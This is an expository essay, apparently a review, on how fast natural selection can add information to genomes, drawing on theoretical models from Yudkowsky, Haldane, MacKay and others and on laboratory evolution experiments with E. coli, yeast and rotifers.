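The measure ignores effort, so an exhaustive search usually scores best, as Tim Tyler pointed out in a comment on that essay. Another commenter, Shane Legg, added that the size of the target is a poor guide to difficulty, since a tiny target is easy to find if a smooth slope leads straight to it, while a larger one can be nearly impossible to find on rough ground. Yudkowsky answered that optimization power is separate from intelligence, which he described as the efficient use of time, computing and other resources. That is a fair answer, but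 comparing two searches then requires measuring bits per generation, per death or per unit of computing.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without reference to improbability, as one that moves toward a small set of end states from a wide range of starting points and keeps doing so when disturbed. His example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites the program's current estimate halfway through, the next steps correct the error and the program still reaches the same answer. A satellite doesn't qualify, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a nudge.

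Flint says the first estimate can be any number, but his program is less robust than that. A negative start leads to minus the square root of two, a start at zero never moves, and a start at 100 makes the estimate diverge to infinity. Evolution has the same limitation, because populations that start in different places can end up on different peaks. Flint's definition suits a population that returns to the same form after a disturbance. It is harder to apply to the history of life, which has no fixed set of end states, and it counts a ball rolling into a valley as a weak optimizer. It also doesn't measure speed, so people debating the limits of selection still use bits.

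Biologists have tried to count the bits of information in real genes. Adami (2011), in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, studied a stretch of 57 amino acids from a family of rodent proteins. With 20 possible amino acids at each position, a random stretch would have about 246 bits of uncertainty. In 810 real sequences, some positions hardly varied and others varied a lot, and the total uncertainty was about 109 bits lower than in a random stretch. The primate version gave almost the same figure, although the information was in somewhat different positions.

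A cruder method counts two bits for every DNA letter that selection protects from change. For humans this gives about 49 megabytes, assuming that selection protects 7% of the genome. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows that this method can greatly overestimate the information when genes interact. In its extreme model, changing any letter alters the effect of every other letter, and a population with a genome of five million letters reaches a local fitness peak after only about 17 beneficial mutations. Every further change would be harmful, so the method counts all five million letters as protected and gives ten million bits, even though nearly all the letters are still random.

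Their own measure asks how much shorter a description of an organism becomes once one knows which types are fit and gives the fittest types the shortest codes. It always comes within four bits of

log₂(number of possible types ÷ number of types at least as fit)

which is Yudkowsky's formula with fitness as the ranking. A typical peak in the extreme model beats its 15 million neighbours, which puts it somewhere around the top one in 15 million of all genotypes, or about 24 bits. That is far more believable than ten million. The drawback is that the formula requires the fitness of every alternative, and there are over a million alternatives for just ten letters of DNA.

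### One bit per generation

The simplest argument for a limit on the speed of natural selection is based on deaths. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) considers two parents with 16 children. In a stable population, on average two of the children live to reproduce, which is one in eight, or three bits of selection. Most mammals have fewer children, and many deaths are due to chance, so he estimated roughly one bit per generation for mammals.

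The fraction of offspring that die limits how much information a population can gain per generation. Suppose half of the offspring die in every generation and children are copies of their parents. A genotype's share of the population can then at most double, which happens if none of its offspring die. A genotype that starts as one in 1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to take over. A random pick would have found it one time in 1,024 at the start, so its takeover is a gain of ten bits, or at most one bit per generation. If three-quarters of the offspring died, a share could quadruple and the limit would be two bits per generation.

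Haldane had reached a closely related result in 1957 by adding up what a replacement costs. While a better variant is spreading, average fitness falls short of what it would be if everyone carried the variant. When the variant's frequency is p, the shortfall is about s(1 − p), and p rises by about sp(1 − p) in a generation. Dividing one by the other gives a cost of 1/p for each unit of increase, and summing from the starting frequency p₀ up to 1 gives

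total cost = ln(1/p₀)

The cost does not depend on the advantage s, because a stronger advantage removes more organisms per generation but for fewer generations. If the variant starts at one in 10,000, the cost is 9.2, so over the whole replacement selection removes about nine times as many organisms as are alive at any one time. The same starting frequency corresponds to 13.3 bits, which measures how surprising it would be to pick the variant at random.

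Haldane thought 30 was a typical cost for species with two copies of each gene. He supposed that a species could spare about a tenth of its reproduction for selection, which allows one replacement every 300 generations. This figure is Haldane's limit, although *Selection As Noisy Channel* gives it as the rate biologists observed. In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that mammals had been replacing DNA letters about once every two years, and concluded that most of the replacements made no difference to fitness.

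In 1961, Kimura had already put the limit at about one bit of information for each doubling of the population. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, revisits his 1995 version, which covers sexual species and measures information in traits instead of DNA. A species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, and another if the standard deviation of its body weights halves from 10 kg to 5 kg. If each pair has n offspring, the long-run limit is about log₂(n/2) bits per generation for all traits together, or three bits for 16 offspring and one bit for four. Worden concedes that his proof was not rigorous.

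### How recombination gets past the limit

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay described a model in which sexual species far exceed one bit per generation. Worden wrote his postscript to refute it. In the model, a genome has G letters, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies.

If G is 10,000 and the letters start out random, the average organism has 5,000 good letters, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 50. Removing the lower half of a bell curve raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the survivors average 5,040. They also vary less than the whole population did. In an asexual species, only new mutations can widen the spread, and most mutations are harmful. In a sexual species, each child takes about half of its letters from each parent, and this reshuffling restores most of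 the spread. The next round of culling raises the average by nearly as much as the first, so the gain per generation stays on the order of √G.

Those first 40 letters add only about half a bit, because they raise each position's chance of being good from 50% to just 50.4%. The same shift adds more bits when the odds are already uneven, and once three-quarters of the letters are good, the population gains over 40 bits per generation. If the population is large enough not to lose good letters by chance, almost every letter is good after roughly 250 generations. Each position has then gone from a 50% chance of being good to near certainty, for a total of 10,000 bits, or about 40 per generation. By the doubling argument, an asexual population would need at least 10,000 generations to gain that much.

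The doubling argument fails here because it tracks whole genotypes and assumes that children copy them. Recombination produces genotypes that neither parent had, and one death can select against thousands of bad letters at once. The two populations lose the same proportion of their offspring and face the same landscape, but the one with recombination gains information 40 times as fast. This is good theoretical support for Yudkowsky's view that how a search works can matter as much as the resources it uses, though only experiments on sex can show how much of the advantage real organisms get.

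Worden has two main objections. The first is that MacKay never properly defined the information being gained. This is a reasonable complaint about counting good letters, but the gain remains when measured in bits. Worden also calls it absurd to treat fitness as a sum. A protein folds according to its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme is missing, so fitness is more like a product than a sum.

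MacKay assumes that the effects of good letters add up, but his results also hold if they multiply. His culling depends only on rank, and the ranking is the same whether each good letter multiplies fitness by 1.01 or adds one point. The assumption is a problem when a change is useful only in combination with others, as is often the case in proteins. It is much closer to the truth for height and many other traits, which depend on large numbers of genes with small effects that roughly add up.

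Worden's own example also depends on whether selection can work on several changes at once. He imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. It evolves in ten stages of four bits, each worth 2%. At the start of a stage, one organism in 16 has the right combination by chance, and this variant needs about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden says he can see no way for sex to shorten the spread of a variant, and he is right about any single variant. But if the stages are useful independently of each other, a sexual species can go through all ten at once, in about 130 generations. If each stage is useless without the one before, they have to evolve in sequence and his figure stands.

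Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound. The information a population gains in one generation is at most

k × N × C

where N is the population size and C measures how much fitness varies within the population. C is one bit if selection alone decides which half of the offspring dies. The factor k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. The older limits are essentially this bound without the N.

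The difference comes from the strength of selection. Without selection, a variant that starts as one copy among N has a 1 in N chance of fixation. Selection strong enough to let only its carriers reproduce would fix it in one generation. This yields log₂(N) bits at a cost of log₂(N), or one bit per unit of cost. The early calculations effectively assumed this case. Weak selection improves the variant's chances only slightly, but its cost is even smaller, so the yield can approach N bits per unit of cost. Under strong selection, much of the cost comes from making the variant spread faster, which doesn't change where the population ends up.

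With 10,000 people and a C of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, since some selection was surely strong and some reversed earlier gains. Clonal interference also limits selection in asexual populations. The bound rules out very little in practice, but it shows that one bit per generation is not a general law.

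### How much information a genome can keep

Mutation damages what selection has built, so some selection is needed just to remove harmful mutations. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay tried to derive from this a limit on the useful content of the human genome. He began with an old principle, "one mutation, one death". A severe mutation kills its first carrier, while a mild one spreads to many carriers before it kills one of them, so he reasoned that removing either takes one death. He calculated that with one bit of selection per generation and one copying error per hundred million letters, selection could protect about a hundred million letters, or 25 megabytes, and the rest of the genome's three billion letters had to be junk.

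Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the result, and its output contradicted that result. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a genome could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay telling readers not to cite the 25-megabyte figure.

The 25-megabyte proof wrongly assumes that one death removes only one mutation. In a sexual species, some children inherit many more harmful mutations than others, and they are the most likely to die. If the average organism carries M harmful mutations, the standard deviation is about √M, so culling the worse half lowers the average by about 0.8√M. A genome of L letters picks up μL new errors per generation, where μ is the error rate per letter. M can be at most a fraction of L, so culling can keep up as long as μL is below roughly √L, which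 means L below roughly 1/μ². For humans that is 10¹⁶ letters, over three million times the size of the genome. Real selection is much less precise than this culling, but the example is enough to refute the proof.

Yudkowsky withdrew his calculation but still thought that species gain information slowly in practice. He pointed out that the Human Genome Project had found fewer than 25,000 genes. That count is consistent with his limit, but equally consistent with one a thousand times higher.

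Hledík and colleagues worked out how much information selection can maintain for a given cost of selection. The table shows several results for a population of 10,000 with the human error rate. The limit for species without recombination comes from the computer scientist Chris Watkins, whom Hledík and colleagues cite.

| Assumptions | Most information maintained, in bits | In megabytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
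| One death removes one mutation (Yudkowsky, withdrawn) | 2/μ | 25 |
| Strong selection, per unit of cost | 0.69/μ | 9 |
| No recombination, at any cost | about ln(N)/μ | about 115 |
| Weak selection with recombination, per unit of cost | about N/μ | 125,000 |
| Capacity of three billion letters | 6 billion | 750 |

Yudkowsky's figure is the right order of magnitude for strong selection, and not far off for asexual species. With recombination and weak selection, a hundredth of a unit of cost would in theory be enough to fill the whole genome with information. Mutation then no longer limits the total, and genome length or interactions between genes matter more.

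Hledík and colleagues simulated weak selection in a population of 40 organisms, each with 1,000 positions where one of two variants gave a 1% advantage. Selection this weak can't keep the better variant fixed at any position in so small a population. Each position ended up with a modest bias, equivalent to having the better variant about two-thirds of the time, or only 0.088 bits. The 1,000 positions together held 88 bits, which required 0.0012 bits per generation. DNA that looks unprotected by selection when each letter is examined alone could therefore still hold a good deal of information in total, though nobody has measured how much the human genome holds this way.

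### What a limit in bits says about complexity

The amount of information selection supplies limits how precisely it can determine the result. With K bits, selection can at best narrow 2ᴷ possibilities down to one. This limit severely constrains asexual species, and it also constrains any adaptation whose parts have to arise in order.

The limit in bits does not restrict how much of the genome does something useful. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, raised this objection in the comments on the 2007 essay. He compared evolution to writing software in which much of the code appears at random, some follows mechanically from other code, and the programmer may correct only K bits. Every line of the finished program might still matter. Yudkowsky accepted the point for new information. For example, if a gene is copied and the copy mutates, the organism gains a second complicated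 protein using far fewer bits than specifying both from scratch. But he replied that every useful letter still needs protection from copying errors, however it arose. He was right, but with recombination this protection can require much less selection than he had calculated.

A species' useful bits also don't simply add up over time. They are information about an environment, and Adami notes that they can be lost when the environment changes, even before any DNA changes. They can also come back quickly. Worden's example is a mole whose eyes have disappeared because one gene switches off their development. If the instructions for building eyes are still intact, the mole's descendants could regain their eyes within a few generations, which would look like a huge gain in information.

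The structure of an animal's brain can also contain far more information than its genome, because much of that information comes from experience. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that learning lets organisms acquire more information than selection can put in their genes, although their environment still limits how complex their behaviour can become.

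Worden uses his limit to argue that human brains contain very little new design compared with those of other primates. He counts 10,000 generations in the last two million years, but at 25 years per generation there were 80,000. At one bit per generation, that would be 80,000 bits, or ten kilobytes, for the whole body. Even if his limit held, ten kilobytes could make a large difference in ability. One extra round of division among the cells that give rise to the brain's neurons would double their number, and the mutation responsible might take only a few dozen bits to specify.

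## Laboratory evidence: population size, mutation rate and sex

In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky guessed that the speed of evolution rises with the logarithm of population size, up to a maximum where every nearby mutation occurs in the population. He admitted that he had eyeballed this instead of doing the maths, and said that laboratory experiments could check it. Microbes suit such experiments because a flask holds millions of them, they go through about ten generations a day, and an experimenter can choose the population size and raise the mutation rate by disabling DNA-repair genes.

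The guess assumes that the benefits of new mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which larger benefits are steadily rarer. A larger population then produces more mutations, but the largest benefit among them grows slowly. If the average benefit is 1%, the best of 100 mutations gives about 5% on average, and the best of 10,000 gives about 10%.

### When beneficial mutations compete

Under the formula 2NUs², the speed of adaptation is proportional to population size, but the formula holds only when successful mutations seldom spread at the same time. In large asexual populations, they do spread at the same time and compete with each other, which is called clonal interference.

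In *Population Genetics and Evolution*, Krug (2018) divides the time a beneficial mutation takes to spread by the time between successful mutations. The result is 2NU ln(N), where N is the population size and U is the number of beneficial mutations per birth. Competition between lineages dominates when this value is far above 1. Krug applies the criterion to the long-running *E. coli* experiment that Richard Lenski started in 1988 with 12 identical populations. With about 33 million cells and 1.7 beneficial mutations per million births, the value is about 2,000. Genome sequencing of the first 60,000 generations found competing lineages on a massive scale, as the criterion predicts.

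Under these conditions, most beneficial mutations are wasted. Some organisms already carry several more beneficial mutations than the average, and a new mutation in an average organism will lose to their descendants. Only mutations near the front of the pack have much chance. In 2007 Michael Desai and Daniel Fisher used this picture to work out the speed of adaptation when every beneficial mutation gives the same advantage:

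v ≈ s²[2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / ln²(s/U)

Here v is the rise in log fitness per generation. *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation* (Neher 2013) cites estimates for *E. coli* close to s = 0.01 and U = 0.00001. With these values, the leading group in a population of a million is on average 1.7 mutations ahead of the mean, so it gains on the rest by about 1.7% a generation. It takes ln(s/U) divided by 1.7%, or about 414 generations, to grow large enough to produce a successful mutant with one more beneficial mutation. By then the mean has also moved up by one mutation, so the whole population gains 1% in fitness about every 414 generations.

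In a population of a billion, the leaders are 3.7 mutations ahead and the same step takes 188 generations. The lead is larger because a new group needs more time to become the majority, and other groups get ahead of it in the meantime. But groups grow exponentially, so in a population a thousand times larger, a new group needs only about ten more doublings to become the majority. A thousandfold increase in population therefore makes adaptation only about 2.2 times faster.

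The table shows how many mutations, each raising fitness by 1%, become fixed per 1,000 generations. The last column uses an approximation from Krug's lectures that works for both small and large populations.

| Population | No competition (2NUs²) | Desai and Fisher | Approximation for all sizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 2 | – | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
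| 1 million | 200 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 1 billion | 200,000 | 5.3 | 6.6 |

The two approximations give somewhat different speeds, but in both the speed roughly doubles as the population grows from a million to a billion. So Yudkowsky's guess is about right for large asexual populations and wrong for small ones.

His maximum is more doubtful. Rouzine, Brunet and Wilke (2007), in *The traveling wave approach to asexual evolution*, predict that the speed of adaptation keeps growing logarithmically with population size until populations are far larger than any in nature. Their prediction assumes that every organism competes with every other, as in a shaken flask. On a surface, a successful lineage can expand only at its edges, and Krug notes that beyond some size, a larger population then adapts no faster. The limit comes from how slowly a lineage crosses the territory, not from a shortage of new mutations.

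### How the sizes of mutations change the law

The formula assumes that all beneficial mutations are equally good, whereas Yudkowsky assumed an exponential distribution. Wilke's *The Speed of Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations* works out the exponential case. As the population grows, the number of mutations fixed per generation approaches a ceiling equal to the average advantage of beneficial mutations. If that average is 1%, at most one mutation becomes fixed every 100 generations. Adaptation still speeds up because the mutations that become fixed have larger advantages, which is the mechanism Yudkowsky had in mind. With harmful mutations left out and U kept at 0.00001, Wilke's formulas give fixed mutations an average advantage of about 6% in a population of a million and 14% in a population of a billion, and adaptation is roughly three times as fast in the larger population. In extremely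 large populations, speed rises even more slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of population size.

Wilke's calculation leaves out the possibility that two moderate mutations in one lineage beat a single large one in another. In *Clonal Interference, Multiple Mutations, and Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations*, Fogle, Nagle and Desai (2008) simulated populations in which either could win, and varied how rare large mutations were. When large mutations were rarer than in an exponential distribution, combinations of moderate ones often beat them, and Desai and Fisher's approach worked better. When large mutations were more common, the largest usually won, but the fittest organisms were still often several typical mutations ahead of the average.

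So the law depends on a distribution that biologists know only roughly. Theoretical arguments suggest that it is exponential, and several experiments are roughly consistent with that, but the most beneficial mutations are so rare that their frequency is hard to measure. Antibiotic resistance seems to be an exception. Krug describes measurements of 48 mutations that make one bacterial enzyme more effective against the drug cefotaxime. If their advantages were distributed exponentially, two separate populations should fix the same mutation first about 4% of the time. The measured advantages imply a much higher figure, especially at high doses, because a few of the mutations are far better than the rest. In cases like this, Wilke expects the speed of adaptation to grow faster than the logarithm of population size.

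### Testing the effect of population size

In 1999 Arjan de Visser and colleagues compared *E. coli* populations of two sizes and with three mutation rates, each factor varying about a hundredfold. According to Wilke, the speed of adaptation barely changed with either factor, except at the lowest mutation rate. This is good evidence that the speed of adaptation isn't proportional to these factors in large populations. But it can't establish that the relationship is logarithmic, because many curves would fit data from only two population sizes.

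Wilke also objects that de Visser's team plotted speed against population size multiplied by mutation rate, which wrongly treats ten times as many organisms as equivalent to ten times as many mutations per organism. For the population of a million above, Desai and Fisher's formula predicts that speed increases 1.4-fold with ten times the population and 2.7-fold with ten times the beneficial mutation rate. The extra organisms are mostly behind the front, while a higher mutation rate also makes organisms at the front produce fitter mutants sooner. Experiments with viruses found a similarly slow increase with population size, but Neher cautions that a slow increase is hard to distinguish from a hard limit.

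Desai and Fisher tested their theory with the biologist Andrew Murray in 2007, using asexual yeast populations with a range of sizes and mutation rates. The results fitted the theory's logarithmic prediction, not a model in which mutations take over one at a time. Neher cites the work as showing that many lineages with a wide spread of fitness coexist at any moment, and Fogle and colleagues cite it for their statement that large asexual populations routinely contain organisms with three or four new beneficial mutations. This variation within populations is the most informative result, because the theory requires it and a plain speed limit would not predict it. Later yeast experiments suggest that a moderate number of large mutations account for most of the adaptation, but succeed mainly in organisms that are already fit. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026)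 applies the formula to populations with many competing mutations.

Yudkowsky added that if good genotypes always have equally good neighbours, fitness should rise at a constant rate. Fitness in Lenski's populations is still rising, but more slowly than before, which Krug attributes to a decline in the typical advantage of new mutations. In Desai and Fisher's formula, halving this advantage, s, from 1% to 0.5% slows adaptation in a population of a million by about 70%. Making the population a thousand times larger would not make up for the loss. In Yudkowsky's terms, the speed of adaptation in a large asexual population depends much more on slope than on resources.

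### Raising the mutation rate

A higher mutation rate produces more beneficial mutations, but also more harmful ones, which are far more common. Wilke's model shows how the two effects trade off. In an asexual population, a beneficial mutation has good prospects only if it arises in a genome free of harmful mutations. If M is the total mutation rate per genome and h the typical cost of a harmful mutation, the share of such genomes is about e^(−M/h). While beneficial mutations are rare enough not to compete, speed is therefore proportional to

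M × e^(−M/h)

The speed is highest when M equals h. If harmful mutations typically reduce fitness by 5%, the best rate is one mutation per 20 births. Tripling that rate cuts the speed to about 40% of its peak.

Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, looked for such a peak. They engineered four strains whose mutation rates spanned a 139-fold range and kept eight populations of each for about 3,000 generations. Every day they diluted the cultures 100,000-fold into fresh medium. The table gives the average gain in fitness over each strain's ancestor, based on maximum growth rate. The standard errors are about 0.07 after 1,000 generations and 0.2 after 3,000.

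| Mutation rate | Gain after 1,000 generations | Gain after 3,000 generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | −0.01 | 0.7 |
| Second lowest | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Second highest | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| Highest | 0.57 | 0.6 |

After 1,000 generations, the populations with the most mutations were ahead. Over the next 2,000 they made almost no further progress on average, while the others caught up or overtook them. Most of the high-mutation populations that ended with low fitness had gained fitness earlier and then lost it.

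The probable cause is Muller's ratchet. When the last organism without harmful mutations dies in an asexual population, its genome is lost, and the best remaining genome has at least one harmful mutation. That genome is then lost in the same way. Krug gives the average number of mutation-free organisms as N × e^(−M/h). The experimental populations had effective sizes (N) of very roughly 50,000. If each mutation reduces fitness by 0.3% (h), about 45,000 organisms would be free of mutations at the lowest mutation rate (M), 0.00034 per genome. At the highest rate, 0.036, the average would be less than one.

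The final differences are not very precise, since 0.6 and 0.7 are indistinguishable with errors of 0.2. The strain with the second-highest rate also started with much lower fitness than the others, which may have given it more room to improve. The early lead and later losses of the highest-rate strain are stronger evidence than the final ranking.

Shibai, Izutsu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation*, tested more mutation rates over a much shorter time. They deleted repair genes to make 12 *E. coli* strains that mutated 6 to 400 times as fast as the normal strain. They then exposed 260 populations to antibiotics, four for each combination of 13 strains (including the normal one) and five antibiotics. Each population grew in a row of small wells, with the dose doubling from one well to the next. Every day for nine days,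 or about 70 generations, the researchers started a new row with about 200,000 cells from the highest dose at which the population still grew well. They measured the speed of adaptation by how fast the tolerated dose doubled.

Resistance generally evolved faster in strains with higher mutation rates, except in the strain with the highest rate. With chloramphenicol and trimethoprim, which stop bacteria from growing, that strain adapted significantly more slowly than five strains with the next-highest rates. With the three drugs that kill bacteria, the drop was not statistically significant. Resistance to one of these three, amikacin, did not evolve significantly faster at higher mutation rates. Shibai and colleagues suggest that a killing drug leaves so few survivors at each new dose that the population is too small to benefit much from extra mutations.

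The exceptional strain also grew poorly from the start. It lacked two repair genes, and Shibai and colleagues could not determine whether its slow growth came from harmful mutations or directly from losing both genes, so their experiment alone can't show that a high mutation rate was the cause. The 2018 experiment is more convincing because its highest-rate strain grew almost normally at first and deteriorated later.

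### What sex adds

Recombination can separate a beneficial mutation from harmful ones in the same genome, as well as bring competing beneficial mutations together in one organism. Suppose a mutation that raises fitness by 3% arises in an organism whose other mutations lower it by 2%. Without sex, the whole genome spreads with an advantage of only 1%, and the harmful mutations hitchhike to fixation. Recombination lets some descendants inherit the beneficial mutation without the harmful ones.

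If sex is useful because mutations compete, it should help large populations more than small ones. Nick Colegrave tested this in 2002 with *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga that can reproduce sexually or asexually. Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, report that sex raised fitness more in the larger populations. This is stronger evidence for the competition explanation than a finding that sex speeds up adaptation, because explanations that don't involve competing mutations don't obviously predict it.

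Tim Cooper raised the mutation rate in *E. coli* instead of the number of cells. His 2007 paper, *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, compares populations that could and could not recombine, at low and high mutation rates. Mutations in one gene, *spoT*, gave an advantage of about 9.4% over the original strain. The advantage was much smaller when Cooper tested carriers against other cells living at the same time, so those cells must have had beneficial mutations of their own. He found five *spoT* mutations in the high-mutation populations and only one in the 16 low-mutation populations. This difference also fits the idea that competition favours mutations with large effects, but it falls just short of statistical significance.

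Yeast experiments show the effect of hitchhiking more clearly. Yeast normally has sex only when it starves, and starvation can itself affect evolution. To separate the effects of sex from those of starvation, Gray and Goddard deleted two genes to create an asexual strain that went through the same starvation but formed spores without recombining. They also raised the mutation rate about tenfold in some populations. All populations then spent 300 generations in either comfortable conditions or hot, salty ones, and the sexual populations went through 11 rounds of sex.

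In comfortable conditions, no group changed significantly in fitness, and sex made no difference. In hot, salty conditions, the sexual populations adapted further than the asexual ones. Extra mutations made no difference to the sexual populations but appeared to limit adaptation in the asexual ones, as would be expected if asexual yeast could not separate its good mutations from its bad ones. With only three populations per treatment, the experiment could have missed small effects.

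In 2016 Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai sequenced yeast populations over about 1,000 generations of evolution, which let them track individual mutations. Harmful mutations hitchhiked to fixation with beneficial ones in asexual populations, but recombination separated the two in sexual populations. Scheuerl and Stelzer (2017), in *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci*, describe this separation as the main benefit of sex in the yeast study, but argue that combining beneficial variants may matter more early on.

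One experiment on sex and adaptation used rotifers, tiny freshwater animals that usually reproduce asexually but have sex when crowded. Some populations had already adapted to scarce food and others to salty water. In water that was both salty and poor in food, neither kind improved over 60 days, which allowed only three or four sexual generations. Mixtures of the two kinds did improve, after a delay. Recombination between the two kinds is a natural explanation. But every population could have sex, so there was no asexual mixture for comparison. The mixtures also started with more genetic variation for selection to act on.

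In *The Evolution of Sex Is Favoured During Adaptation to New Environments*, Becks and Agrawal (2012) tested whether rotifers would evolve to have more sex when they needed to adapt. They kept ten populations in familiar conditions and moved ten to new ones, with several thousand animals in each. Over 70 days, or about 45 asexual generations, the tendency to have sex rose in the populations that were adapting, then fell as adaptation slowed. In the populations kept in familiar conditions, it declined without rising first. A second set of ten populations, moved later, also showed the rise.

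At the height of adaptation, animals from sexual eggs in these populations had up to 30–50% more offspring over their lives than animals from asexual eggs. But when Becks and Agrawal compared the sexual and asexual offspring of randomly chosen parents, sex lowered average fitness by about 20% in adapting populations and by 30% to 45% in settled ones, because it broke up combinations of genes that worked well together. Sex also made the offspring more varied. In settled populations, the best tenth of sexual offspring were less fit than the best tenth of asexual offspring, but in adapting populations they were fitter. These exceptional animals left many descendants, who inherited both the good combinations and the tendency to reproduce sexually.

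The rotifer experiments therefore show a benefit from sex within a few dozen generations, which matters for how a faster search could itself evolve. Becks and Agrawal measured the frequency of sex and the fitness of sexually produced offspring, so their results don't show how much faster a sexual population adapts than an asexual one. None of these experiments measured gains in bits, so they can't confirm the fortyfold advantage in MacKay's model. They do support Yudkowsky's broader claim that changing how the search works can speed it up without a larger population, as long as there is something to adapt to and enough useful variation to recombine.

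### From flasks to the history of life

Competition between mutations also occurs outside the laboratory. Neher describes it in influenza, which goes through several adaptive changes a year as it evades human immunity. He also notes that insects in large wild populations have evolved resistance to pesticides several times independently. The flask experiments are probably a fair guide to how large asexual populations evolve.

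Microbe experiments are a worse guide to evolution in animals and plants than in microbes. Most start from a single cell, so adaptation has to wait for new mutations. Burke (2023), in *Embracing Complexity*, points out that sexual populations already contain a great deal of variation, and that this existing variation accounts for most adaptation in laboratory fruit flies. Fly experiments also tend to run for fewer than 100 generations with fairly small populations, so new mutations have little chance to contribute. When one lineage takes over an asexual population, the variation disappears and has to build up again, whereas selection in a sexual population changes small stretches of chromosome and leaves variation elsewhere in place. The effect of multiplying an asexual population by a thousand is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the same increase in a species of fish. Burke recommends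 yeast experiments that start with crosses between different strains, since these combine large populations with regular sex.

Harmful mutations also affect adaptation differently in humans and asexual bacteria. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* describes simulations of 20,000 people with 23 recombining chromosomes and two harmful mutations per birth, more than 50 times the highest total mutation rate in the 2018 *E. coli* experiment. The harmful mutations slowed adaptation only modestly, and fairly rare beneficial mutations were enough to outweigh them. The rate at which mutation starts to do more harm than good in a flask of asexual bacteria therefore doesn't apply to humans.

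Laboratory conditions are also much simpler than natural ones. Becks and Agrawal acknowledge that the advantage of sex in their rotifers was brief on an evolutionary timescale. It would persist in nature only if environments kept changing quickly enough, and only field studies can show whether they do.

The biggest gap in this evidence concerns slope. An experimenter can choose the population size and the mutation rate, but s depends on which improvements are available to *E. coli* or yeast in a particular medium. Most of the events in Yudkowsky's history of life, such as the first cells and the first animals, made new kinds of improvement possible. None of these experiments includes an innovation on that scale, so they can't show how much one would change s, or for how long.

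## Landscapes and evolvability: how the search itself changes

The steady cumulative gains Yudkowsky describes require the slope of the fitness landscape to stay the same as a population climbs it. Two long experiments in constant environments show how far real populations depart from this assumption.

### Shrinking gains

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested two formulas for the rise of fitness in Lenski's *E. coli* populations. In both, w is average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

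hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)

power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

An earlier study had fitted a hyperbola and a power law to fitness over the first 50,000 generations. The hyperbola levels off at a fitness of 1.70. The power law has no ceiling, but after the early generations each doubling of elapsed time adds only about 7% to fitness. To see which predicted better, Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 competitions between a common rival and frozen samples of nine populations. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, more than either the power law (3.9%) or the hyperbola (1.3%) had predicted.

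Fitness gains have still slowed greatly. According to the power law, fitness was 1.26 after 2,000 generations and 1.72 after 60,000. If fitness had kept rising at the pace of the first 2,000 generations, it would have reached almost nine.

The main reason seems to be epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the genotype. In these bacteria, a beneficial mutation usually helps a fit organism less than an unfit one. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a simple model with this property and clonal interference produces the power law. *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* points out that harmful mutations also do more damage in fitter organisms. That would not obviously follow if gains were shrinking because the bacteria were approaching a peak and running out of improvements.

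Yeast shows the same slowdown. In *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations*, Johnson, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) kept 205 populations in three environments. Most gained fitness rapidly in the first few hundred generations and more slowly afterwards, but new mutations kept fixing at a steady rate in the 90 populations that were sequenced. Counting fixed mutations would therefore hide the slowdown, because many of them are passengers; 40–45% did not change a protein.

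There were exceptions. The ancestral yeast had a broken gene for making adenine, one of the building blocks of DNA, and a few populations repaired it. Their fitness jumped and stayed above that of the others. Some populations with two copies of each gene also adapted slowly at first and then much faster. Nothing suggests that the search had changed in these populations, so adaptation can speed up sharply just because a population finds a large improvement by chance.

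### Paths that are too long to climb

Epistasis can also turn a good mutation into a bad one. Suppose that mutation A or mutation B alone lowers fitness by 5%, but the two together raise it by 8%. Telescopic Turnip's *The computational complexity of progress* gives the example of an eyeball and an optic nerve, neither of which is much use without the other. A population with neither mutation can't reach the pair by single uphill steps, unless a third mutation, C, provides a way round:

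none (1.00) → C (1.02) → A and C (1.04) → A, B and C (1.06) → A and B (1.08)

Every step increases fitness, but the population takes four steps instead of two and finally loses the mutation it started with. Kaznatcheev (2013) describes such a detour in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* and then shows how long such detours can get.

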